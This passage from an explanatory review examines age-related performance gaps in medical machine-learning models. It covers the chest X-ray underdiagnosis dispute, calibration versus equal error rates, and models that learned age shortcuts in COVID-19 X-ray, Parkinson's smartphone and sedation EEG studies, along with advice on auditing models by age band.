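| 400 | 10.0% | 13.5% |
| 1,600 | 7.5% | 12.8% |
| 10,000 | 6.0% | 12.3% |

With 100 patients the two bands look identical. If younger patients have an error of 6%, collecting more data closes the first band's gap with them but leaves most of the second band's. A plateau includes bias as well as noise, so it does not prove that the task is harder, and the developer should also try a more flexible model. Chen and colleagues warn that the plateau is hard to estimate from samples of practical size. In their test on the notes of 25,879 intensive care patients, errors fell with more data for all five ethnic groups, and some of the gaps between groups shrank.

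The skin-lesion experiment has too few points for a learning curve, since the number of training images from people over 80 was 237, 824 or 822. Rolf and colleagues fitted curves to the same archive and found that, for patients aged 55 and over, the error (1 − AUROC) was proportional to n^(−0.2). Images of younger patients made almost no difference. On this curve, going from 237 to 824 images cuts the error by only 22%, and halving it takes 32 times as many images. A large gap could therefore remain after balancing even if it came entirely from a shortage of examples.

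The fitted plateau was close to zero for both age groups, which does not support the idea that older skin is inherently harder to classify. But a very slow decline is hard to distinguish from a plateau over a few thousand images, and Rolf and colleagues caution against relying on the individual estimates. Their curves also show that images of older patients helped predictions for patients under 55, which may explain why the youngest band did so well with 117 images.

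Adding training examples from an age band can also make no difference because the model already handles those patients' data the same way as everyone else's. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied the share of older patients in chest X-ray training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total fixed. Accuracy for older patients stayed the same. By contrast, a skin-image network was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training data included none from that source.

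Alloula and colleagues attribute the difference to how far apart the network's internal representation places two groups of patients with the same diagnosis. They prove that if the groups overlap closely, changing their proportions in the training data can have only a small effect on either group's accuracy beyond its effect on overall accuracy. A developer can measure the overlap before paying for more data.

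The chest X-ray network had already trained on a random sample of all ages, and the experiment varied only the later fine-tuning. The result therefore does not show that a network trained on no older patients would do well on them, and the failures on babies suggest it would not.

*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) recommends adding patients from an age band, or using a less flexible model, when a model does worse in that band because of variance. When it does worse because the task is harder, the paper recommends better measurements. Older patients may be harder to diagnose because they more often have several illnesses at once. In standard chest X-ray datasets, the oldest patients also have the most wrong labels, and random label errors in a test set can make a model look worse than it is.

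Forcing equal error rates on groups whose tasks differ in difficulty mostly harms the group with the easier task. Petersen and colleagues call this "leveling down". As an example of improving the data instead, they cite a study by Daneshjou and co-workers, in which fine-tuning on extra images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses of skin disease greatly reduced the differences in performance between people with different skin colours.

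## The dispute over missed disease in younger chest X-ray patients

The skin-lesion experiments deliberately varied the age mix of the training data, so a change in the errors had a known cause. Most audits start from a finished model, so the auditor measures its errors in each age band and then has to decide how to interpret any gap between bands. Since 2021, researchers have disagreed about one such gap, in which chest X-ray networks labelled sick young patients as healthy more often than sick older ones.

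### The 2021 finding

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on each of three public American collections (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14) and on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. The networks received only the image. Software had extracted the disease labels from radiologists' reports, and the label "no finding" meant that it had found none of the listed diseases.

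The team measured the missed-disease rate, the share of patients with a disease whom the network labelled "no finding". This rate is 1 minus the sensitivity for disease of any kind. They used one cut-off for all patients, chosen to maximise the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms.

Patients aged 0 to 20 had the highest missed-disease rate in MIMIC-CXR, where they supplied 2.2% of the images, and in the combined data, where they supplied 2.4%. The highest rate was among patients aged 20 to 40 in CheXpert and among those over 80 in ChestX-ray14. The ChestX-ray14 test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80, and the researchers treat that result with caution. In MIMIC-CXR, women, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid also had higher rates.

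The groups with more missed disease mostly had fewer false alarms, in which a network finds disease in a healthy person. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reasoned that if the networks were just making more random errors in these groups, both missed disease and false alarms would have increased. They concluded that the networks were selectively underdiagnosing these groups and might amplify mistakes that doctors already make.

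Their confidence intervals come from five training runs tested on the same patients, so they show how much the results vary between runs but not how much they would vary with different patients, which matters more in a small age band.

### The objections

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the gaps could have at least three causes. The groups differ in age and other characteristics and in how common disease is, and doctors may have mislabelled some groups more often than others. Depending on race, 7 to 9% of women over 40 in CheXpert had the "no finding" label, compared with 14 to 21% of women under 40. They argued that with differences that large, a single cut-off will produce different error rates.

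The remedy depends on the cause of the gaps. If the same X-ray features indicate the same disease in every group, developers can correct the gaps by reweighting the data or adjusting the cut-offs. If doctors missed more disease in one group, the labels are wrong, and the main remedy is to label the images again.

Bernhardt and colleagues also objected to the test data, which were a random part of the same collections and so contained the same labelling mistakes. If doctors had overlooked disease in many young patients, a network that repeated their mistake would look more accurate than one that correctly found the disease. An auditor who reads the gap as underdiagnosis has to assume that the test labels are right. But then the training labels are right too, and the networks could not have learned underdiagnosis from them.

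This is a strong argument against the idea that the networks copied doctors' mistakes, but it does not rule out other faults, such as too few young patients in the training data. Bernhardt and colleagues claimed only that the experiment could not settle whether the networks were fair.

Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) published a second critique, also in *Nature Medicine*, titled *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, and a reply to both critiques followed that year. The 2021 team had already argued that missed-disease rates should be equal even where disease is less common, because a low base rate does not help a sick person whose disease the network misses. They had also found that, among patients labelled "no finding", a smaller share of the young than of the old were actually ill. This result fits the critics' explanation, and the team attributed it to the lower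 rate of disease in the young.

### How a calibrated model can miss more young patients

A model can miss disease at different rates in younger and older patients even when its risk estimates are exactly right. In an invented example, every patient has a true risk of either 2% or 30%, the model gives each patient the correct risk, and doctors flag everyone above 20%. The age bands differ only in the share of patients who have the higher risk.

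| | 100 younger patients | 100 older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 2% risk | 90 | 50 |
| Patients at 30% risk (flagged) | 10 | 50 |
| Expected number sick | 4.8 | 16 |
| Sick and flagged | 3 | 15 |
| Sensitivity | 62.5% | 94% |
| Healthy and flagged | 7 | 35 |
| False-positive rate | 7% | 42% |
| Share of flagged patients who are sick | 30% | 30% |
| Share of unflagged patients who are sick | 2% | 2% |
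| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The model misses 37.5% of the sick younger patients and 6% of the sick older ones. It also raises fewer false alarms among the young. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this pattern as evidence of selective underdiagnosis. Here it appears even though the risk estimates are perfect, because most younger patients have reassuring measurements, and so a larger share of the sick ones do too.

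Equal error rates and equal calibration cannot both hold here. If b is the base rate and v is the share of flagged patients who are sick, then

false-positive rate = sensitivity × b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v

Everyone flagged has a 30% risk, so calibration fixes v, the share of flagged people who have the disease, at 30% in both bands. The term b/(1 − b), where b is the base rate, is 0.050 for the younger band and 0.190 for the older one. At equal sensitivity, the older band's false-positive rate would therefore have to be 3.8 times as high. The two false-positive rates could then match only if the base rates were equal or the model never flagged a healthy person.

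A hospital could still force the error rates to match by ignoring some of the model's predictions. For example, it could flag all 10 high-risk younger patients plus a random 24 of the 90 low-risk ones, and leave a random 11 of the 50 high-risk older patients unflagged. Sensitivity would then be about 73% and the false-positive rate about 32% in both age bands. But the hospital would flag 73 people instead of 60 and find about 15 of the 21 sick patients instead of 18.

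The hospital could instead lower the cut-off only for younger patients, which would flag 90 more people to find about two more cases. That may be worthwhile if the disease is deadly and the follow-up test is cheap, but the gap in sensitivity alone doesn't show whether it is.

### What dropping age does to an audit

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows which measures should be equal across groups if a model is as good as its inputs allow. This depends on how the groups differ, and two of the paper's cases apply directly to age.

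In the first case, the measurements contain everything relevant, so people with the same measurements have the same risk at any age. The invented example fits this case. The best model doesn't need age as a feature and is calibrated in every age band, but its error rates differ between bands.

In the second, the base rate differs with age, but sick people's measurements look the same at every age, and so do healthy people's. For example, the base rate might be 3% at age 40 and 15% at age 75, with the same test as before, which detects 80% of sick people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. A model without age has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate at both ages. But if there are equal numbers of patients at each age, it gives everyone who tests positive a risk of 44%, when the true risks are 20% at age 40 and 59% at age 75.

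A model with age estimates risk correctly in both age bands. With a cut-off of 30%, it flags patients with positive tests only in the older band, so its sensitivity is 80% at age 75 and zero at age 40. An auditor who compared only error rates would prefer the model without age, although its risk estimates are wrong for both bands.

These results depend on the assumption that the data represent the patients the model will serve. Pfohl and colleagues show that if both illness and symptoms affect who gets into a dataset, even the best model for that dataset can be miscalibrated in the wider population. The audit would not reveal this miscalibration, because its test patients entered the dataset the same way.

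### Test sets with matched ages and disease rates

All three critics joined a follow-up experiment. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and set a cut-off that gave an overall missed-disease rate of 20%. They compared racial groups and the sexes, not age bands, but age still complicated the racial comparison. Black patients were on average 5 to 8 years younger than White and Asian patients in CheXpert, and 2 to 5 years younger in MIMIC-CXR.

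The team then resampled the original test set, drawing images at random with repeats allowed, to build new test sets in which the racial groups had equal numbers and similar ages and disease rates. The table shows the missed-disease rate before and after resampling.

| Patients | CheXpert, original | CheXpert, resampled | MIMIC-CXR, original | MIMIC-CXR, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% |
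| Asian | 20% | 20% | 17% | 19% |
| Black | 23% | 20% | 25% | 21% |

The racial gap disappeared in CheXpert and mostly disappeared in MIMIC-CXR. The missed-disease rate is calculated only from sick patients, so changing the ratio of sick to healthy people can't alter it by itself. It can change with which sick patients are in the test set, including their ages and diseases, so matching the ages probably removed much of the racial gap. That would fit the 2021 finding that networks miss more disease in younger patients, but it doesn't explain the age gap itself.

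Networks trained on one hospital's images and tested on the other's had nearly the same gaps, so the gaps seem to depend more on the test patients than on the training data. But the same software labelled both collections, so shared labelling mistakes could also explain the similar gaps.

Resampling did not remove every gap. Among patients with fluid around the lungs, the CheXpert network detected it in 77% of White patients and 71% of Black patients before resampling, and in 78% and 72% after. Differences in age and disease rate do not account for this gap, so it is more likely to reflect a real fault in the network or the labels.

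The networks had also picked up signs of age from the images, and *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) found the same in networks for eye and skin images.

### The September 2025 audit of three datasets

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network on each of several public collections and measured its performance by age on held-out patients from the same collection. Three of the collections, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and the Spanish PadChest, included patients' ages. The results are averages over six labels (five diseases and "no finding"), and the cut-offs were chosen using patients of all ages.

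| Collection | Age | Share of the data | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Under 40 | 19.1% | 0.60 | 78% | 27% |
| | 40–64 | 48.6% | 0.88 | 91% | 73% |
| | 65 and over | 32.3% | 0.75 | 79% | 49% |
| ChestX-ray14 | Under 40 | 31.8% | 0.85 | 81% | 21% |
| | 40–64 | 56.3% | 0.94 | 90% | 72% |
| | 65 and over | 11.9% | 0.61 | 92% | 10% |
| PadChest | Under 40 | 6.3% | 0.68 | 77% | 29% |
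| | 40–64 | 31.1% | 0.97 | 81% | 70% |
| | 65 and over | 62.6% | 0.82 | 78% | 68% |

Specificity was worst for patients aged 65 and over in ChestX-ray14, who made up 11.9% of that collection. Averaged across the six labels, the network gave a label to about 90% of the older patients who should not have had it. Rafferty and Rajan attribute poor results like this to under-representation.

Their figures only partly fit that explanation. People aged 65 and over made up most of PadChest, yet the network did better on those aged 40–64, who were half as numerous. Under-40s made up almost a third of ChestX-ray14, but the network's specificity for them was only 21%. In all three collections, it did best on the 40–64 group, whatever that group's share of patients.

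Each network trained on a single age mix, so the design cannot separate the effect of having few examples from other causes. The age bands may also differ in which diseases patients have, how severe the diseases are and how often the labels are wrong. *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* (2024) used a stronger design. It varied each group's share of the training data, as Alloula and colleagues did, and tested on sets with equal numbers of normal and abnormal images and equal shares of each group.

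Some of the figures also come from very few patients. ChestX-ray14 had 31,419 images after filtering. A tenth of them formed the test set, and about 370 of those came from people aged 65 and over. If pneumonia was equally common at all ages, about seven of those 370 images showed it, yet pneumonia counts for a sixth of the average. PadChest had 48 images of a collapsed lung, so the test set would have had about five across all ages. Rafferty and Rajan give no confidence intervals for the age bands.

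The low AUROCs are still a concern because the invented example does not explain them. In that example, the calibrated model had almost the same AUROC in both age bands, and only the error rates at the cut-off differed. The network's AUROC was 0.61 for older patients and 0.94 for the middle band, which means it ranked older patients poorly at every cut-off, though the difference in case mix may exaggerate the gap.

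Rafferty and Rajan also asked two radiologists to check 120 images from each of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels, though agreement on "no finding" was 75 to 85%. This supports the critics' worry about using such labels to judge a network. The check did not compare age bands, so it is unknown whether labeling errors affect some bands more than others.

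*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found similar gaps in a newer kind of model, trained on both images and text. In MIMIC-CXR, the model's missed-disease rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. Groups with more missed disease again had fewer false alarms, so the gap alone isn't enough to tell whether the model is at fault or the groups have different risks.

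### What forcing equality costs

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, measured the downsides of pushing models towards equality between groups. They used records from Stanford's hospitals (198,644 patients), an American insurance database (8.1 million) and an intensive care database (26,170) to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. They compared groups by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by age in six bands, which gave 25 combinations of database, outcome and grouping.

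Base rates differed greatly by age. In the Stanford data, 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, compared with 4.0% of those aged 75 to 89. The researchers trained each network to minimise

prediction error + λR

where R measures how far the groups' predictions differ and λ sets how heavily that difference counts. Some versions of R compared all patients, some compared only those who had the outcome, and some compared patients with and without the outcome separately. The last of these corresponds to equal error rates.

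Without the penalty, the AUROC differed substantially between groups, but the predictions were well calibrated in each group, much as in the invented example. The penalty worsened several measures of performance in nearly every group. For readmission, one penalty made the predictions for the six age bands almost identical, cutting the measured difference from 0.041 to 0.001. It did so by making the model worse for all ages, with the AUROC falling sharply in every band.

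That result is for the strongest penalty the researchers tried. A more narrowly targeted penalty can reduce performance less. In the X-ray experiments by Kurian and colleagues, the slope penalty barely lowered the AUROC.

Stanford HAI's *Promoting Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Risk Prediction* (2022), a policy brief by the same three researchers, goes further, stating that no technical solution to unfairness in these models avoids a loss of accuracy. Their experiments support this for penalties during training, but other remedies can have different effects. In the skin-image study by Rolf and colleagues, adding images of older patients also improved predictions for younger ones.

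Separate cut-offs for each age band avoid retraining, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that a cut-off chosen from a small group is imprecise, and that the number of cut-offs multiplies when auditors combine age with sex, race and insurance. They add that matching both error rates across groups may require making some decisions at random, as in the hospital example.

### How to audit a model by age

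The auditor should set the age bands, labels and cut-off before looking at the results. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021) points out that such choices affect the conclusions and recommends documenting them. A band of 0 to 20, for example, combines newborns with university students, and the tests on children's X-rays found very different errors at those ages.

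The next step is to count the patients, rather than the images, with and without the disease in each age band. Several images of one person carry less information than the same number from different people, and MIMIC-CXR has almost six images per patient.

The auditor should then check calibration. Suppose the predicted risks of 400 patients in an age band add up to 20 cases, but 30 occur. The 95% interval around 30 runs from about 20 to 43, so the model probably underestimates risk in that band, though the shortfall could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half of the true risk. The auditor should also check low and high predictions separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total.

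The audit should then give the AUROC for each age band, and the sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off that doctors will use, all with confidence intervals. If a model detects 24 of 30 cases in a band, its sensitivity is 80%, with an interval of about 63% to 91%. If it detects 240 of 300, the sensitivity is the same but the interval narrows to 75% to 84%. For measures without a simple formula for the interval, the auditor can draw a random sample of patients with replacement, recalculate the measure, and repeat this a thousand times or more to see how much the result varies.

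Matching the two age bands' case mix can then show whether a gap in error rates comes from the patients or the model. In the invented example, the auditor could count each high-risk younger patient five times and each low-risk one 0.56 times, to give the younger band the same mix of risks as the older one. The younger band's sensitivity then rises from 62.5% to 94% and its false-positive rate from 7% to 42%, exactly the older band's figures.

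If the model were wrong about younger patients, so that those it gave a 2% risk actually had a 6% risk, sensitivity after the same matching would be 83% in the younger band and 94% in the older one, and the model's error would account for the remaining gap.

After matching, the 100 younger patients provide only about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones. The auditor also has to choose what to match on. Matching on predicted risk, as here, is in effect another test of calibration, while matching on diagnosis and severity tests whether the model detects the same illness equally well at different ages. Pfohl and colleagues recommend basing this choice on explicit assumptions about why the groups differ.

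Matching cannot correct wrong labels. If a gap between age groups remains after matching, doctors who have not seen the original labels should examine a sample of images from each age band, including images labeled healthy.

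## COVID-19, Parkinson's and sedation models that picked up age without being given it

Some of the chest X-ray networks in the dispute over missed disease had picked up signs of patients' ages from the image alone. A model's predictions can therefore depend on age even when age isn't an input. How much this matters depends on how well the other inputs reveal age and whether using age helps the model fit the training data.

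### How well other data reveal age

*Prediction of chronological and biological age from laboratory data* describes a blood-test model that predicted age with an average error of about 4.8 years, and separate models trained for four age bands. The last column shows the average error from guessing the middle of the band for everyone, if ages were evenly spread within it.

| Age | Average error of the model (years) | R² | Average error from guessing (years) |
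|---|---|---|---|
| 1–17 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 4.2 |
| 18–44 | 5.15 | 0.44 | 6.7 |
| 45–64 | 2.20 | 0.77 | 5.0 |
| 65 and over | 4.30 | 0.25 | 5.2 |

Blood tests reveal a child's age almost exactly, but among people over 65 they are only a little better than guessing.

Some of the age information probably comes from which tests a person had, not from the results. The developers replaced missing results with the average. In the 45–64 band, the five most useful inputs were tests for two herpes viruses, toxoplasma, HIV and the chickenpox virus, probably because the survey ran some of these tests only up to a certain age, so a filled-in average marked a person as older. Hospital records can reveal age in the same way, because doctors order different tests for patients of different ages.

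How accurately models can estimate age from images varies just as much. The brain-age model that de Lange and colleagues tested had a typical error of about 5 years, while the skin-lesion networks that Raumanns and colleagues trained in 2026 had errors of 13 to 15 years, about as large as those from guessing. But age can mislead a model that can't estimate it precisely, and in the COVID-19 data the model only had to tell a small child from an adult.

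### COVID-19 X-rays compared with X-rays of small children

In early 2020, researchers who wanted to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays had a few hundred images of patients with the disease, nearly all of them adults. Many took their comparison X-rays of people without COVID-19 from a public collection that Kermany and co-workers published in 2018. Those images came from a children's hospital in Guangzhou, China, and show patients aged 1 to 5.

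*Uncertainty-driven ensembles of deep architectures for multiclass classification* (2020) used 4,273 X-rays of children with other kinds of pneumonia, 1,583 of healthy children and 576 of adults with COVID-19. A program that could only tell adults from children would find every COVID-19 case in this set with no false alarms, giving an AUROC of 1. On an adult hospital ward, it would flag everyone, giving an AUROC of 0.5.

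In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues reviewed 61 studies in detail and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Sixteen of the studies used the children's collection for comparison, often without mentioning the patients' ages. Roberts and colleagues concluded that a model trained this way is "merely detecting children vs. adults". The 2021 journal version covers 62 studies, according to the University of Cambridge's *Novel Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2*.

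The mistake was easy to make because many researchers knew the collection by a different name from Kaggle, a data-sharing website. Other people had also merged it with other collections and published the result as a new dataset. Researchers also rarely checked ages, or at least rarely reported them. Of the 37 neural-network studies in the review, 26 gave no demographic details for their training and test groups.

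### How researchers found the shortcut

In June 2020, *COVID-CXNet* warned that a model could make the right decision for the wrong reason because children's lungs differ from adults'. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, listed 12 studies that had compared children aged 1 to 5 with COVID-19 patients whose average age was over 40. The children's rib cages are visibly smaller, and neural networks can learn to recognise size, so lung size could serve as a proxy for age.

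*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* provides more direct evidence, from a team that had trained its own model on one of the merged datasets. The team made heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, and its doctors wondered why some maps marked the shoulders. In small children, the growth plates at the top of the arm bones have not yet closed, so a shoulder shows whether the patient is a child. The team then traced the images to their sources and found that every "normal" and "viral pneumonia" X-ray came from a child.

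Roberts and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Maguolo and co-workers cut the lungs out of the X-rays before training. The networks still identified which collection an image came from, with AUROCs from 0.92 to almost 1, and predicted COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.68.

### Results on outside data

*Twin Augmented Architectures for Robust Classification of COVID-19 Chest X-Ray Images* (2021) tested models trained on X-rays of adults with COVID-19 and on the children's X-rays. The test set had 31 X-rays of COVID-19 and 310 of other pneumonia, and 287 of those 310 came from an American collection in which most patients are adults. The models labelled almost every image as COVID-19. If a model labelled all 341 images that way, only 9% of its positive results would be correct.

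An age shortcut would produce that result, but age can't be the whole explanation. Models trained with comparison images from CheXpert, a collection of mostly adult X-rays, did even worse. The paper attributes this to the smaller number of CheXpert images.

*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) reports that a published model called CoroNet was 35% accurate on outside images, about the same as choosing at random among three diagnoses. Almost all the children in the training data for that test came from one source of images without COVID-19. But the data also contained other potential shortcuts, such as disc-shaped markers on COVID-19 X-rays from one source and a different image size in another.

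Ben Ahmed and colleagues left the children's X-rays out of their experiment. They trained a network on COVID-19 images from Germany and pneumonia images from the United States. Its AUROC was 1.00 on new images from the same two sources and 0.38 on images from elsewhere. When both kinds of image came from the same regional health system in Spain, the AUROCs were 0.96 and 0.63. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) also used comparison images from outside the children's collection, and their networks lost half of their predictive performance at new hospitals. Replacing the children with adults would therefore have removed one shortcut but left others.

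DeGrave and colleagues add that a test on outside data can miss a shortcut that the outside data also contain. A model that only detects adults would do well on any outside test set that compares adults with COVID-19 to healthy children. In one study that Roberts and colleagues reviewed, the supposedly outside test set contained both collections the developers had trained on.

### Parkinson's disease and the ages of smartphone volunteers

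In the COVID-19 data, the two groups' ages did not overlap. The mPower study of Parkinson's disease had a milder version of this problem. It began in March 2015 as an iPhone app open to adults in the United States. Participants reported whether a doctor had diagnosed them with Parkinson's, then did short tests, such as walking 20 steps with the phone in a pocket. The disease makes movement slow and stiff, which the phone's motion sensors can record.

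In *Crowdsourcing digital health measures to predict Parkinson's disease severity* (Sieberts, Schaff and colleagues, 2021), the 2,155 volunteers without the disease were much younger than the 660 patients, with a mean age of 34.7 (standard deviation 14.2) compared with 60.6 (standard deviation 10.7). *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning* (2018) assumes that younger people are more comfortable with technology and so more likely to join a study run through an app.

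None of the mPower papers discussed here gives an AUROC for age alone in the whole sample, but the means and standard deviations allow an estimate. If ages in both groups followed a bell curve, the chance that a random patient is older than a random volunteer without the disease would be

AUROC = Φ((60.6 − 34.7) / √(10.7² + 14.2²)) = Φ(1.46) = 0.93

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A model could therefore appear excellent by estimating age from the way people walk.

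Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018), in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, measured how much Parkinson's models picked up age without being given it. They trained two kinds of model on walking data from mPower, without an age feature, and both had AUROCs above 0.81. They divided the participants into six groups (young, middle-aged and senior men and women) and shuffled the diagnoses within each group. Older groups still had more patients than younger ones, but shuffling removed any other link between walking data and diagnosis. A model trained and tested on the shuffled data could therefore beat an AUROC of 0.5 only by using age or sex. Over many repetitions, the average AUROC was about 0.7.

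To estimate how much of the original performance came from the disease, they used the formula

corrected AUROC = 0.5 + (observed − shuffled) × s₀/s₁

Here "shuffled" is the average AUROC after shuffling within groups, s₁ is the standard deviation of those AUROCs, and s₀ is the standard deviation after shuffling across everyone. The corrected AUROC was about 0.66. It may still be slightly too high, because ages still vary within each of the three bands. With two bands, the researchers missed a large part of the age effect, and with four they captured nearly all of it.

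*PhoneMD* (Schwab, 2018) used only participants aged 45 and over, because few younger people had a diagnosis. The table compares the results. Sieberts and colleagues' figures come from a smaller group of patients and healthy volunteers, chosen to be similar in age.

| Participants | Age and sex alone | Phone data alone | Phone data with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults (Chaibub Neto and colleagues) | about 0.93 (age only, estimated) | above 0.81, or 0.66 after correction | not reported |
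| Aged 45 and over (Schwab) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Similar ages (Sieberts and colleagues) | 0.63 | not reported | 0.87 (best of 36 models) |

Even after younger people were excluded, age and sex predicted the diagnosis at least as well as the phone tests did, although people in the test group had used the app for about 25 days on average. Adding the phone tests to age and sex raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.85. A reader who saw only the 0.85 would not know that age and sex accounted for most of it.

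The best model in Sieberts and colleagues' comparison is better evidence that phones can detect Parkinson's, since predictions from age and sex alone were poor there. But only 14 of the 36 models beat those predictions, and only two by a statistically significant margin. Among people aged 75 and over, predictions from age and sex alone were better than those of all the leading models.

The test group was also small, with 89 people. The paper reports 21 patients and 68 healthy volunteers, but its breakdown by sex implies about 60 patients. With either split, a model that guesses at random would typically have an AUROC about 0.07 above or below 0.5.

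*Longitudinal voice biomarker trajectory modelling for Parkinson's disease severity*, a July 2026 paper, cites a finding by Straczkiewicz and co-workers that ignoring age, sex and other illnesses can substantially distort results from mPower.

### A sedation model that lost accuracy between age bands

Anaesthetists can use the brain's electrical activity to help judge how deeply a patient is sedated. Ramaswamy, Kuizenga and colleagues (2020), in *Frontal electroencephalogram based drug, sex, and age independent sedation level prediction*, trained models to distinguish awake from deeply sedated people using 44 measurements of brain waves. The data came from 204 recordings of 66 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 70, and age was not an input. The title describes the prediction as age-independent, but according to the abstract, the system's performance is "drug, sex, and age specific".

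The team trained its best model, a collection of decision trees, on one age band at a time and tested it on each band. The table gives the AUROCs, with training bands on one axis and test bands on the other, but it is unclear from the paper which is which.

| | 18–35 | 35–50 | 50–70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–35 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 35–50 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 50–70 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The average is 0.89 within an age band and 0.78 between bands, a 12% loss that the paper rounds to approximately 10%. On either reading of the table, the losses are smallest between the two older bands.

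Decision trees compare each measurement with fixed thresholds. As an invented example, suppose a type of brain wave has a strength of 4 in awake young adults and 10 in sedated ones, but 2 and 5 in older people. A threshold of 7 separates awake from sedated young adults but classifies all the older people as awake. Earlier studies had shown that the effect of anaesthetics on brain waves changes with age.

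The loss may be smaller than it appears in the table. The paper describes testing on one left-out recording at a time in one place and one left-out volunteer at a time in another. Each volunteer gave about three recordings, so if the team left out only single recordings, the model could have learned a volunteer's brain-wave patterns from that person's other recordings. This would have raised the AUROCs within each band. The confidence intervals for those AUROCs are also wide, from about 0.77 to 0.95.

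Training on one sex and testing on the other also reduced the AUROC, by 8 to 9%. When the team trained on volunteers of all ages and both sexes, the AUROC was 0.87, nearly as high as within a single age band. Training on the full range of ages therefore recovered most of the loss without an age feature.

### Does leaving age out make a model neutral?

The idea that a model is neutral about age, or fair to people of all ages, if it doesn't receive their age depends on several assumptions:

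1. The model does not receive the patient's age.
2. The other inputs do not reveal age.
3. If they do reveal it, training does not lead the model to use it.
4. A model that doesn't use age works equally well for all ages.

The argument needs the fourth assumption and at least one of the second and third.

Blood tests in children and X-rays that show growth plates reveal a patient's age even when the model isn't given it. Blood tests in people over 65 reveal less about age. A developer can check for this by training a second model to predict age from the same inputs.

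Training rewards any pattern that reduces error, including signs of age whenever age helps to predict the label. It does not favor signs of pneumonia over the shape of a child's shoulder. In the mPower data, models trained on shuffled diagnoses reached an AUROC of about 0.7 with only age and sex to learn from.

Leaving age out of a model does not ensure that it works equally well at all ages. The sedation model had learned how sedation looks in one age band, and sedation looks different in another. The experiment gives no evidence that the model estimated anyone's age. In the earlier example of a test at two base rates, the model without age also gave wrong risks at both ages.

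A model without age as an input gives the same prediction to any two patients whose other inputs are identical, whatever their ages. This can be desirable, but it doesn't make the model equally accurate across ages. If a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old have the same brain waves but only one is sedated, the model must be wrong about one of them.

### Harmless and harmful uses of age

A model that uses information about age isn't necessarily flawed, since Parkinson's disease is more common in older people and COVID-19 pneumonia is rare in small children. Chaibub Neto and colleagues define a confounder as a variable that creates a spurious link between the inputs and the outcome. This usually happens when the variable's relationship to the outcome is different in the training data than among the people the model will serve. By this definition, the same use of age can be harmful in one setting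 but not in another.

In the mPower sample of 660 patients and 2,155 other volunteers, a 65-year-old has a 78% chance of being a patient under the bell-curve assumption. In the general population, about 1 in 100 people of that age have Parkinson's. A model that had learned the sample's age pattern would greatly overestimate the risk for a healthy 65-year-old. It would also lose much of its apparent ability to rank people if it were used only on those in their sixties with a tremor.

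By contrast, suppose developers train a model on a random sample of a clinic's patients, and doctors use it at the same clinic. If the model infers age from blood tests and gives older patients a higher risk because they are ill more often, removing the age information, for example by adversarial training, would make its predictions worse.

### Matching at recruitment

The most reliable way to prevent an age shortcut is to recruit patients and healthy people of similar ages. The WATCH-PD study did this for Parkinson's disease. According to *Wearable Sensor-Based Assessments for Remotely Screening Early-Stage Parkinson’s Disease*, it enrolled 82 patients and 50 healthy people at 17 research centres, and the groups were demographically similar except that more of the patients were men. Sex could therefore still act as a shortcut, though age should not. The drawback is a much smaller sample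 than that of mPower, whose walking test had 4,799 participants.

Researchers can also match after the data are in, by keeping only patients and healthy people of similar ages. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found that this stopped their models from learning age, as the average AUROC after shuffling fell from 0.7 to 0.5. But matching afterwards discards most of the data when the groups differ as much as they did in mPower. Sieberts and colleagues had 1,984 people available for testing and kept 89. The standard deviation of a guessing model's AUROC is

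√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀))

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people with and without the disease. It rises from 0.014 for the full group (614 and 1,370) to about 0.07 for the matched one, which makes it much harder to show that one model is better than another.

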